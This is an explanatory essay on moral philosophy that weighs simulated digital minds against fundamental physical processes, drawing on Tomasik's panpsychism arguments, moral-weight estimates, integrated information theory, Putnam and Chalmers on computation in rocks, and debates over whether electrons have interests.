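# Weighing Digital Computations against Physical Processes When the Moral Exchange Rate Is Unknown

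## What is being weighed against what?

Anyone who compares benefits across different kinds of beings has to decide how much each kind counts. Philosophers have mostly asked this about people and other animals. The question becomes stranger if minds can run on computers as well as in brains, and if the simplest physical events, such as two atoms colliding, also have some slight moral importance. A person who takes both possibilities seriously and thinks that value adds up needs an exchange rate between the value of minds and the value of physical events, but nobody knows what it is.

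Suppose a foundation can spend a fixed sum in one of two ways. It can improve one hour of experience for each of 1,000 people simulated on a computer, or it can cool a cloud of gas so that 10³⁰ fewer collisions between atoms take place. Suppose also, for the example, that each collision is very slightly bad. Which purchase does more good?

The simulated people, if they are minds at all, are digital minds, whose states arise from a computer rather than a living brain. They carry out intelligent computation, which is information processing organised as a mind or agent. Human brains do this too, so people and simulated people are on the same side of the comparison. On the other side are basic physical processes, which are events at the level of particles, atoms or fields that are not organised into a mind.

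The substrate of a mind or computation is the material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the substrate makes no difference in itself. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics, retells it in *Which Computations Do I Care About*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Scientists replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that behave in exactly the same way, and it is hard to say which chip would end the person's mind. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, however, treats it as an open question whether consciousness can arise in many materials or only in something close to the biochemistry of neurons.

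### Three inputs

To choose, the foundation needs to know how many of each thing there are, how much each one matters, and how much its money can change them.

Moral weight is the importance of a given benefit or harm to one kind of being or process, relative to another kind. The ratio between two moral weights is an exchange rate. In the foundation's case, the break-even rate is 10⁻²⁷ of an improved hour per collision, because at that rate 10³⁰ collisions equal a thousand improved hours. If a collision counts for only 10⁻³⁰ of an improved hour, the simulated people's improved hours count for a thousand times as much as the gas collisions, and if it counts for 10⁻²⁴, they count for a thousandth as much. Nothing in physics or computer science determines which of these rates is right.

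In an essay on suffering in fundamental physics, also at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik estimates that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, while Earth has 10³⁰ bacteria, 10¹⁹ insects and 10¹⁰ humans. If one hydrogen atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) as a person, hydrogen and humanity would have equal total sentience. He notes that this figure would depend on the state the people were in, since someone in great pain counts for far more than someone with an itch.

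Even counting physical processes involves choices. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, while the Planck length, the scale at which length is thought to stop being meaningful, is about 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the units counted could be much smaller than atoms. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that particles are only excitations of fields, like waves in an ocean. If so, it is unclear how many separate things there are to count. Atomic events also happen far faster than thoughts, so an exchange rate per second can differ greatly from a rate per event. An exchange rate between a person and an atom means little until someone specifies what each is doing and for how long.

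The best-developed work on moral weight concerns animals. Muehlhauser (2018), in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, imagined a fixed amount of money that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. To estimate the benefit of each option, he multiplied the weight of the species (adjusted for the chance that it has moral standing at all) by the number of individuals, the minutes of experience affected and the size of the improvement. He warned that this simple product fails when the weights themselves are uncertain. With humans fixed at 1, his illustrative ranges ran from 0.00005 to 10 for chickens and from 0.000001 to 20 for fruit flies, the latter spanning a factor of twenty million. These were guesses that a person with certain intuitions might make. A guess about atoms has even less to go on, because atoms lack the nervous systems that flies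 have.

Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* defines moral weight more narrowly, which makes it easier to calculate with. On this definition, an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare, the total amount of welfare it could realise, and equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. In a made-up example, human welfare runs from 0 to 100 and chicken welfare runs from −5 to 5, a tenth of that range. If a hen in a conventional cage lives at −2.5 and a hen in an aviary at −1.25, moving a hen from the cage to the aviary gains 1.25 units, or 1.25% of the human range. Over a year, that equals 0.0125 of a year of healthy human life per hen. The whole calculation assumes that a point on the chicken scale and a point on the human scale measure the same thing. Nobody has proposed a scale with a best and a worst state for a cloud of gas.

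The counts are so large that it is easy to overlook how much action can change. If nothing the foundation does can change how much physics occurs, the physics side of its sum is zero, however many atoms there are. Tomasik raises a version of this worry: if the morally relevant quantity in physics tracks energy, conservation of energy may leave the total fixed. Managing atoms one at a time also looks hopeless, since any device that managed an atom would itself consist of many atoms. The remaining option is to change physical systems in bulk, for example by changing their temperature. Tomasik speculates that a far more capable civilisation might convert the sun's matter into heavier elements if it turned out that processes in stars were worse than processes in asteroids. He calls trying to find out which are worse almost absurd at present.

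### The program and the matter that runs it

Every digital computation is a physical process, so the foundation is choosing between two physical processes rather than between a computation and a piece of physics. When the simulated people talk to one another, charges move through transistors and the machine gives off heat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates abstract computation, which mathematicians study, from concrete computation, which happens in a device. On the simplest account of how they connect, a device runs a program if its physical states map onto the program's states and change in step with them. This account is very permissive. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label the first and third temperatures "0" and the others "1", the rock has computed the sequence 0101, as a simple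 logic gate would if its output were fed back into it. Some philosophers therefore add the condition that each state must cause the next. The rock fails this condition because the sun causes its temperature changes. Yet even under several of these stricter accounts, every physical system performs at least some computation. Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, remarks that it seems obvious that a laptop and a brain compute while a bucket of water does not, but that this is harder to justify than one would expect.

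The word "computation" does not by itself separate minds from matter. The disagreement is about the level of description at which to assign value. Someone who assigns it at the level of the program values the minds that are running and treats the moving charges only as the means of running them, while someone who assigns it at the level of matter values the physical events, whatever they compute.

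The two ways of counting can give different results even for a single machine. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argued that two brains in exactly the same state contain two experiences rather than one, partly because torturing someone would not become harmless if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere. He then imagined taking a computer that is built from copper wires and runs a mind, and sliding a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that the two halves can no longer affect each other. There are now two computers running the same program and, on Bostrom's view, two streams of experience. The split doubles the program-level count but hardly changes the matter-level count. Bostrom counts at the level of the program, and takes a single logic gate to be far too simple to have any experience. Tomasik notes that the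 case could also suggest that the quantity of computing material matters, although he doubts it.

Temperature makes the two counts diverge in the opposite direction. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature. That minimum is about a hundred times lower at 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, than at room temperature. An ideally efficient computer could therefore run the same simulated people in the cold and give off a hundredth of the heat. The count of physical events might then change a great deal even though the count of minds stays the same.

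One can also count at both levels, valuing the parts and the whole they make up, as Tomasik is inclined to do. This counts people twice, once as minds and once as collections of atoms, but the second count adds very little. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and if each counted for 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person, together they would add less than 10⁻⁴² of a person. At that weight, matter could outweigh minds only because of the matter outside people's bodies.

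### Two kinds of not knowing

The foundation has to act before it knows the answers. The usual tool for this is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure has a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then drug B has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and so does C. Drug A has an expected value of 90, so Jill should prescribe it, even though she knows that either B or C would cure the patient completely.

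A rule that assigns numbers to outcomes in this way is a utility function. Its units are arbitrary. If Jill multiplies all her numbers by ten, drug A wins by 900 to 0 instead of 90 to 0, but her choice stays the same.

Jill's uncertainty is factual, because she knows what she wants for her patient but lacks a piece of information about two drugs. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a different case. Alice has £20, which could buy her a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, but she does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, which further research on bed nets would not resolve.

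The foundation faces both kinds of uncertainty. How many collisions the cooling would prevent is a factual question, but whether a collision counts for anything is harder to classify. Panpsychists hold that consciousness, in some form, is present in the basic constituents of the physical world. If consciousness is a definite property that a thing either has or lacks, panpsychism is true or false in the way that a claim about drug B is, and a person can be factually uncertain about it. Tomasik instead thinks that panpsychism is an attitude people adopt towards physical processes, so someone who wavers over it is in Alice's position rather than Jill's. This disagreement matters because averaging works smoothly only when the values share a common unit, a quantity that stays the same under every hypothesis. Jill has such a unit. The argument that the foundation should bet on minds because more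 would then be at stake depends on whether the foundation has one too.

### Who has the problem

Most people will not be troubled by the foundation's choice, and many have a principled reason not to be. The problem arises for someone who believes that value can be added across separate things, that larger numbers of them matter more, and that the weight of a very simple thing may be tiny but not zero. That person need not accept every assumption Rethink Priorities makes when comparing animals, such as the claim that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare. Someone who values complexity or beauty for its own sake could give weight to a nebula without thinking that anything in it feels.

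The most common solution is to give particles a weight of exactly zero. The Global Priorities Institute notes that many philosophers tie moral standing to sentience, others to consciousness of any kind, and others to certain desires or to agency. Someone who holds one of these views and denies that particles have the required property can multiply 10⁸⁰ by zero. But this works only if they are certain. If they think there is even a small probability that particles have moral standing, they still have to multiply that probability by 10⁸⁰.

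People who think morality consists mainly of constraints, such as never killing an innocent person, will not rank the two purchases by their summed benefits. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the numbers in an expected-value calculation can represent the strength of the reasons to choose an option, whether or not those reasons concern good consequences. So someone who believes in constraints but also sees a reason to help others that grows with the number helped faces the same comparison as the foundation. Tomasik doubts the addition for a different reason. He thinks the universe is one connected whole and that cutting it into parts to be summed is ultimately a mistake, but he keeps summing because he has found nothing better.

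One can also accept that numbers matter but deny that they matter in proportion. Expected utility theory does not require twice the welfare to count as twice the utility, and if utility levels off towards a ceiling, going from 10⁶⁰ atoms to 10⁸⁰ may add almost nothing. Some philosophers go further and hold that no number of trivial harms can outweigh one grave harm. On their view, an hour of agony for a single simulated person would outweigh any number of trivial harms in the gas.

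## Why might basic physical processes count morally?

If a collision between atoms has exactly zero moral weight, the foundation should help the simulated people and ignore the gas. In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, an essay at Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that the weight may be above zero. He started out sceptical, and he presents his case as several weak arguments rather than one strong one. Two of them concern how many atoms there are and how fast they move. With the rest, he tries to show that an atom has some moral weight for those quantities to multiply.

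### The sum at a fixed weight

All the hydrogen in the observable universe counts for as much as humanity if each atom counts for 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person over the same stretch of time. This break-even weight is 10¹⁰ people divided by 10⁸⁰ atoms. At a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰, the hydrogen counts for ten billion times as much as humanity, and at 10⁻⁸⁰ it counts for as much as one person. The same division gives a break-even weight of 10⁻²⁰ for each of Earth's bacteria and 10⁻⁹ for each of its insects.

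The figure of 10⁻⁷⁰ is not an estimate of an atom's moral weight. Brian Tomasik had no numerical estimate of an electron's moral weight, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), the notes of his discussion with its analyst Luke Muehlhauser.

The figure is still useful because it is much smaller than a natural first guess. If a person's weight were shared equally among the atoms of the body, each would get about 10⁻²⁸, and hydrogen would outweigh humanity by about 10⁴² to one. Anyone who gives atoms a positive weight and wants people to come out ahead must therefore hold that organisation adds enormously to the weight of matter. That is reasonable, since a person differs from a cloud of the same atoms in almost every way that people care about, but the increase would have to be more than about 42 orders of magnitude.

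If someone is sure that a hydrogen atom has 10⁻⁶⁰ times the moral weight of a person, the comparison between hydrogen and humanity doesn't depend on the unit. In human units, hydrogen's total is 10²⁰ and humanity's is 10¹⁰. In atom units, the totals are 10⁸⁰ and 10⁷⁰. Hydrogen's total is 10¹⁰ times larger in both cases. The choice of unit could affect the result if they were unsure of the weight and had to average over possible exchange rates. As long as they are sure, a critic has to dispute the weight itself or the way they count.

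Tomasik's argument from speed lowers the break-even weight further. He suggests that small-scale processes have higher "clock speeds" than thoughts and may therefore deserve more weight per second. Suppose that an atom has a trillion events a second and a person has ten moments of experience. Each second then contains 10⁹² atomic events and 10¹¹ human moments, and the totals are equal if an atomic event has 10⁻⁸¹ times the weight of a human moment. Tomasik adds that plasma, the most common phase of ordinary matter, changes quickly inside stars and so looks more "lifelike" than a solid.

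Whether speed matters depends on whether moral weight belongs to each event or to an atom over a period of time. If it belongs to each event, twice as many events count for twice as much, but if it belongs to an atom over a period, the number of events doesn't matter. One reason to count events in minds is that a simulated person running at double speed has twice as many thoughts in an hour. Nothing comparable shows that a fast proton does more of anything that matters.

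### From a reflex to a pair of protons

Tomasik gives basic physical processes a positive moral weight mainly because he can find no point at which a process becomes too simple to matter. He compares a hand pulling back by reflex from a hot stovetop with two nearby protons repelling each other because both have a positive charge. Both cases fit the description "withdraw when a certain condition holds."

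Many people will answer that an unconscious reflex does not matter either. Tomasik then asks them to also consider the burn's later effects in the brain, where the signal spreads until the event becomes "neurally famous" and the person feels it. He says the effects of the protons' repulsion could also spread, by disturbing nearby particles and leaving traces from which physicists could later infer that it had happened.

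The comparison between the protons and the reflex proves less than it seems to. The description fits both because it leaves out nearly everything about them, and it would also fit an automatic door. The omitted details may include whatever makes a burn bad. Tomasik accepts that the reflex is astronomically more complex in its lower layers and claims only that the protons are "not wholly different" from it.

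Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, imagines describing a living brain to a stranger in full physical detail, including its firing neurons and brain waves, but without words such as "vision" or "feeling". The stranger would probably conclude, wrongly, that the brain was an automaton. So the impression that an insect or a metal ball merely reacts is poor evidence that it feels nothing. This weakens one objection to counting basic physical processes morally, but it gives no reason to think that a proton feels anything.

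Small size is also a poor reason to dismiss a system morally. A yellow ribbon tied round an oak tree and a transistor a few dozen nanometres long can each carry one bit of information. Tomasik takes this to show that what a system does matters more than how big it is. This is a reason not to dismiss a tiny computer that runs a human mind, but a much weaker reason not to dismiss an atom, which is simple as well as small.

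Tomasik infers from the lack of sharp breaks in physics that the value we assign to systems should not jump either, although it may fall very steeply. One can accept this and still assign no value to protons, because value could decline smoothly as systems become simpler, reach zero somewhere around, say, bacteria, and stay there.

Dreamless sleep is a harder case for Tomasik, because a sleeping brain keeps all its neurons and atoms, yet the sleeper seems to feel nothing. He replies that the sleeper may have a very low degree of consciousness, or a very slow kind, since the waves of deep sleep often run below one cycle a second, compared with about forty for some waking rhythms. More speculatively, the sleeper may have experiences but form no memories of them. These replies show that sleep does not refute panpsychism, but also how hard it would be for any observation to count against it.

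### Theories that reach down to particles

Some theories of consciousness attribute some consciousness to simple systems without appealing to resemblance. The best known is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Its central quantity, phi, measures how much more a system is than the sum of its parts.

To find phi, one takes a set of elements, each with at least two possible states, and works out what their present state implies about their past and future states. One then cuts the connections where this makes the least difference and measures how much changes. If nothing changes, phi is zero and the system as a whole has no experience. Any maximum above zero, however small, means some experience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has argued that even a proton can have phi because it emerges from the interaction of its quarks, as Scientific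 American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* explains.

Tomasik cites IIT in support, but it fits his view badly. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, denied that everything is conscious. They held that a heap of sand has no experience as a heap, even if its grains do, and that a network in which signals flow only forwards has none. They also held that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. If that is right, the foundation's simulated people would count for almost nothing in its sum, while particles in the gas might still have a trace of experience. This conflicts with Tomasik's view that the computation matters and the substrate does not.

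IIT also limits what can be counted. Tononi and Koch (2015) say that an experience belongs to one definite set of elements and runs at one definite speed, with each human experience lasting about a hundred milliseconds. If a system's effects are more integrated at a coarse scale than at a fine one, only the coarse scale counts. *Shannon information and integrated information*, a 2024 statement of the theory, adds that any collection of units divides completely into non-overlapping conscious systems, some of them negligibly small. We would then multiply by the number of these systems, which need not equal the number of atoms. Fast events inside a slower conscious system would add nothing to the total, so the argument from speed would be much weaker.

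The theory is in dispute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that it implies a simple circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in data, would be far more conscious than a person if someone built it large enough. Tononi sent a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson made public in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tomasik agrees with Aaronson that the example reveals a flaw, so he can't rely much on what IIT implies about protons.

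He also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that even thermostats may have experiences. Chalmers reasoned that if they do, experience is probably everywhere, because every causal interaction carries information. But someone could think that a thermostat has a little experience because it senses a temperature and switches the heating on or off in response, without thinking that two colliding atoms do. Including the atoms requires accepting that information of any kind is enough for experience.

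Accepting one of these theories still does not provide an exchange rate. Tononi and Koch concede that nobody can yet calculate phi precisely for a realistic system, and a proton's share could be more or less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's.

### Does a rock run every program?

Tomasik's theory of mind is a form of functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything with the right organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. Many think the right organisation is that of a computer program, so they need to know which programs a physical system runs. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system runs every program.

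In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. One example is an automaton that alternates between A and B, matched to a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of physical states, s₁ to s₇. If "a" means being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" means being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton would. The same relabeling works for any automaton and almost any object, including the sun-warmed rock that computed 0101.

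Putnam thought this result refuted functionalism. If having a mind consists in running the right program, and a rock runs every program, then a rock has every kind of mind, which he considered absurd. Tomasik, who calls himself a liberal functionalist, accepts the inference but doesn't think it refutes functionalism. He takes the proof to show that simple physical systems have some degree of mental life.

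Read literally, however, the proof gives him far too much. The rock would contain a person in agony and a person in bliss, as would every other rock, whatever anyone did to it. In a separate essay on how to interpret a physical system as a mind, also at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik proposes to use every interpretation at once and to give the contrived ones less weight. In simplified notation, the value of a physical system p is

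value(p) = Σ V(c) × w(p, i),

where i is a way of reading the system as a computation c, V(c) is the moral value of that computation, and w(p, i) is the weight of the reading. The weights for each system add up to 1. One option is to make w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into the computation's states.

Each extra bit in the translation halves the weight. To find a person in a rock, the translation must supply nearly all the detail of the person. Even 1,000 extra bits, far too few for a person, would divide the weight by about 10³⁰¹, and 10⁸⁰ atoms could not make up for that. Only very simple readings keep much weight. For example, any physical process runs an automaton that moves once from "before" to "after". Tomasik allows that such computations may have too little value to dominate the total, but he also thinks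 one could accept that they do.

Chalmers objects to the proof itself, arguing that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. To run a program, a system must follow the program's rules reliably, so that whenever it is in a state that corresponds to P, it goes on to a state that corresponds to P's successor. The rock might have done something else if a cloud had passed over at 12:03. The system must also be one that would have followed the rules for states it never entered, and Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee this.

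Chalmers strengthens Putnam's argument before answering it. Suppose an object contains a clock that keeps ticking whatever happens and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. This object meets both conditions for running every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to specify a mind. Adding inputs and outputs does not quite solve the problem. A device that always outputs zero, if it also has a dial and a record of its inputs, would count as running an elaborate test for prime numbers that happens always to output zero.

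He solves this by describing a mind as an automaton whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another in the way the program specifies. A Putnam-style imitation with only three parts would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, which is impossible for a rock.

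Some critics doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances can affect what it feels. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on a single run. An example from Tomasik supports the critics' doubt. Suppose a program is conscious when it runs on a certain input. A programmer replaces its variables with the values they will take on that input and deletes every branch that will not run. The shorter program does almost the same things, yet Chalmers's conditions make it a worse candidate for consciousness. IIT implies that unused capacities can matter in a similar case. Tononi and Koch hold that a silent neuron can contribute to experience, but that it stops contributing if a drug disables it, even though it was not firing before.

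The dispute is still open. Percy (2024) examined several computational accounts of consciousness and found that each faces pressure to weaken one of three claims: that computation has a causal role, that the substrate does not matter, or that the account can avoid near-panpsychism. He thinks a more complex account may still avoid the problem.

Tomasik's case for the moral importance of physical processes does not depend on whether Putnam or Chalmers is right about rocks. Tomasik's weights and Chalmers's conditions both rule out human minds in rocks, but both still allow trivial computations there. Chalmers says that every system implements a one-state automaton and that most implement a two-state one. The remaining question is whether running a trivial automaton has any moral value, and Putnam's proof does not help answer it.

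### Does everything count a little?

Muehlhauser and Tomasik discussed this question in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, both were functionalists who thought that everything about the mind is physical. Both also expected to find no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, just as there is none between software that recognises faces and software that does not.

Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagreed about what lies far beyond the blurred region. Muehlhauser, who assumed that moral weight requires consciousness, held that a system has neither unless it has certain features interacting in the right way. Tomasik held that each feature, such as learning from rewards or thinking about one's own thoughts, adds something by itself. He pictured "conscious" as a cluster of points in a space of possible things. Every point in the space is a finite distance from the cluster's centre,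 so in his view everything fits the concept to some degree. His argument from continuity needed this premise to rule out a smooth decline to zero.

In the notes' example, a human fits "conscious" to 99% and an electron fits it to about 0.01%. This degree of fit cannot be the same as moral weight, because the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons would then outweigh humanity by about 10⁶⁶ to one. Tomasik cares less about simpler systems, and whether basic physical processes dominate depends on how steeply his concern falls as complexity decreases.

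Muehlhauser replied that nobody uses other concepts this way. "Furniture" has vague boundaries, but an electron is not furniture to even a tiny degree. Someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel a little affection for sea slugs just because they differ from it by a finite amount. Tomasik discusses a similar objection, that a steering wheel doesn't drive a little just because a whole car can drive. He calls the point valid and accepts that it may limit how much consciousness we should attribute to physics.

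Tomasik replied to Muehlhauser that people ignore remote cases in ordinary talk because those cases make no practical difference. An agent that wanted to maximise the number of tables would have to decide how much an electron counts as a table. If the answer were anything above zero, enough electrons could outweigh an ordinary table. This is true, but the agent could decide that an electron counts for nothing. Needing a rule does not mean that the rule must give a positive number. The geometry does not require one either, since one can measure fit so that it reaches zero at some distance from the centre. Tomasik's view is consistent, but he has not shown that a person who cares about minds must adopt it.

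If an atom has zero moral weight, neither more atoms nor faster ones can change the total. If its weight is positive, every increase in the count adds to the total, and a discovery about the size or age of the universe could change what matters most. Tomasik argues that even a weight far below 10⁻⁷⁰ might be enough for physical processes to outweigh minds in the very long run, because empty space will outlast every mind.

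Tomasik and Muehlhauser could still end up with the same priorities if Tomasik's concern fell steeply enough, or if he treated weights below some very small cut-off as zero. But he would have to choose the cut-off, and nobody's intuitions can distinguish between values this small. If an atom had a weight of 10⁻⁷⁰, a cut-off of 10⁻⁶⁵ would remove physics from the sum, while a cut-off of 10⁻⁷⁵ would leave its total weight equal to humanity's.

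No experiment is likely to settle the matter, because the two sides agree about what brains and electrons do. One weak test, mentioned in the notes, is to have both sides learn many more facts and see which way their intuitions move. Meanwhile, a person who favours Muehlhauser's view without being certain of it has to average over both views, which a fixed weight had let her avoid.

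## Could anything be good or bad for a particle?

Even if the atoms in the foundation's gas have some faint experience, the foundation has no reason to cool the gas unless collisions are bad for the atoms, and it is not obvious that anything can be good or bad for an atom. A thing might be conscious yet have no interests, because nothing that happened to it would make its life go better or worse.

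Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, conclude that if panpsychism is true, electrons probably matter morally, but that this probably doesn't change how anyone should act. They work with Russellian panpsychism. Physics describes what mass and charge do, such as how strongly two electrons repel each other, but not what mass and charge are in themselves. Russellian panpsychists hold that they are very simple experiences, and that human experience is made up of these simpler ones. On this view, an electron is a subject, meaning something that has experiences, although it need not think.

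### From experience to interests

Gottlieb and Fischer assume that anything whose life can go better or worse for it has moral standing, meaning it matters morally to some degree. They then give two reasons to think an electron's life can go better or worse.

The capacity for consciousness may be enough by itself for things to be good or bad for a being, a view Lee (2025) defends in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*. Gottlieb and Fischer test this view by imagining a being called Grey, whose only experience is of a uniform grey field. Nothing seems to go well or badly for Grey, but they say this depends on what welfare is. If knowledge is good for whoever has it, and having an experience is a kind of knowledge, then Grey has a little of something good. But both claims are controversial, and Grey would have the same small good at every moment, whatever anyone did.

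The other reason is that electrons may have valenced experiences (ones that feel good or bad). Suppose Jane breaks her leg. Russellian panpsychists want to be able to deduce her pain, in principle, from her particles' experiences and how the particles fit together. Gottlieb and Fischer do not see how anyone could do this if those experiences had no valence. Some philosophers reduce unpleasantness to something else, such as a kind of desire, but panpsychists usually hold their view because they think reductions of experience fail.

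Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, call this the genetic argument and doubt its main premise. They think valence might arise when elements that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant combine in a certain way. The electrons in Jane's brain have the same mass and charge when she is in agony as when she is enjoying a sunset. If their simple experiences are what mass and charge are in themselves, those experiences are presumably the same in both cases, so the arrangement of the electrons must account for the whole difference between agony and enjoyment. If arrangement can do that, it may also be able to produce valence from neutral parts.

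An electron's behaviour does not settle the question either. Tomasik suggests that electrons "very crudely engage in nociception", the detection of harmful stimuli, when they move away from one another. Roelofs and Kuske answer that an electron might equally be moving because it enjoys the distance, and that a balance of forces might be bliss or torment. This symmetry is some evidence that electrons feel neither good nor bad, unless the genetic argument works, in which case they feel one or the other and we cannot tell which. Even in people, avoidance is a poor guide to suffering. *Panpsychism and Moral Status*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that spinal reflexes can pull a limb away without the person feeling pain, and that a few people report pains they do not find unpleasant.

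### Which kind of consciousness counts?

Sentientism is the view that some form of consciousness is necessary and sufficient for moral status. Roelofs and Kuske distinguish several versions. For broad sentientists, any experience is enough, so if panpsychism is true, every fundamental particle has moral status. Narrow sentientists require valenced experience. Motivational sentientists require experience that presents its subject with reasons to act, so they would grant moral status to an imaginary being that had goals but never felt pleasure or pain. A panpsychist who accepts the narrow or motivational version can hold that electrons lack moral status because they lack the required kind of experience.

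Roelofs and Kuske therefore expect panpsychism to have mostly moderate effects on ethics. Other people may be confident that mammals and birds matter but unsure about insects, whereas a typical panpsychist would be confident that insects matter but unsure about plants.

*The Ethical Implications of Radical Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Roelofs and Kuske, 2024) examines an argument against sentientism. According to the argument, panpsychism and sentientism together imply "panmoralism", the view that even electrons have moral status, which panpsychists cannot accept. Roelofs and Kuske quote the philosopher Keith Frankish, who thinks that a property found everywhere cannot be ethically significant by itself. They reply that few panpsychists will agree, because the case for panpsychism treats consciousness as a deep and important property.

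Morozov (2025), in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, is more pessimistic. He thinks that there are good reasons to accept both panpsychism and sentientism, but that together they erase the moral difference between living and lifeless things. He examines four possible solutions and finds fault with each.

Panpsychists could adopt narrow or motivational sentientism. Morozov objects that we judge what animals feel by analogy with ourselves and can't do the same for particles. He also poses a dilemma. If a reductive account of valence succeeds, panpsychism loses its advantage over ordinary physicalism. If valence is irreducible, either particles have it, and the problem returns, or it appears from nowhere in complex creatures, the kind of jump panpsychists want to avoid. Roelofs and Kuske's proposal may escape this dilemma, since the elements they imagine could be akin to valence without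 being pleasant or unpleasant, but nobody has worked out how this would work.

Panpsychists could instead say that particles have only the ingredients of consciousness, such as qualities that nobody experiences until they belong to a mind. Morozov replies that panpsychists would then have to explain how subjects appear, which is just as hard.

They could also say that pain matters because a creature judges it to be bad, not because of how it feels. Morozov imagines a slime that feels pain but cannot judge anything, and a robot that works like a person but feels nothing. Tormenting the slime seems wrong, while we have no reason to worry about the robot's welfare.

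Finally, panpsychists could accept that lifeless matter has moral status. Morozov names this strategy after the Manichaeans, who believed that even walking on the ground hurt nature. Some panpsychists defend it by appealing to concern for the environment. Morozov answers that such concern usually rests on the interests of living things, so it doesn't support duties towards lifeless matter.

Morozov regards the problem as a serious obstacle to panpsychism but not a refutation. It should trouble someone who wants their beliefs about minds and morals to fit together, but it is weak evidence about what electrons are like, because the claim that electrons suffer could be both inconvenient and true.

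### How much would an electron matter?

One could grant that electrons have moral standing but say that they hardly matter. Gottlieb and Fischer illustrate two ways to do this with a choice between helping five humans and helping 2,500 pigs. If each human and each pig would gain 5 units of welfare, but a pig's welfare counts for a thousandth as much as a human's, helping the humans is worth 5 × 5 = 25 and helping the pigs is worth 5 × 0.001 × 2,500 = 12.5. Someone who rejects this discount can reach the same totals by holding that each pig would gain only 0.005 units because pigs have less capacity for welfare.

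Gottlieb and Fischer doubt that either method makes electrons trivial. A discount needs a justification, and one they explore is that some beings are replaceable. A new rosemary bush can replace a dead one, but a new child does not make up for the loss of another. If people are irreplaceable because each has a conscious point of view, electrons would be irreplaceable too, since they also have one. If the reason is self-consciousness, infants may be replaceable. Some philosophers also think that every experience includes a minimal awareness of oneself, in which case electrons may have that as well.

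An electron can exist for as long as the universe does and may have experiences without a break, so Gottlieb and Fischer infer that its total capacity for welfare could be far greater than a person's. That depends on how much welfare it has at each moment. The universe is about 170 million times as old as an 80-year-old person. If an electron counted for 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person at each moment, its whole existence so far would amount to about 10⁻⁶² of a human life, and it would have to last about 10⁷² years to equal one. In any case, the foundation needs to know how much its purchase would change an electron's welfare, and that change may be a tiny part of the electron's lifetime total.

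### Can anyone help an electron?

Everything people do moves electrons, but moving an electron may not affect how well its life goes. Gottlieb and Fischer's best candidate for an action that would affect it is pair annihilation, in which an electron collides with its antiparticle, a positron, and the two become photons. If death is good or bad for a being because of the future it takes away, annihilation either deprives the electron of a good future or spares it a bad one.

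They raise three problems. Death may be neither good nor bad for the one who dies, as Epicureans hold. Electrons may turn out not to be fundamental, and whatever is fundamental may be harder or impossible to affect. Most seriously, nobody knows whether an electron's life is good or bad overall, so nobody knows whether annihilation harms or helps it.

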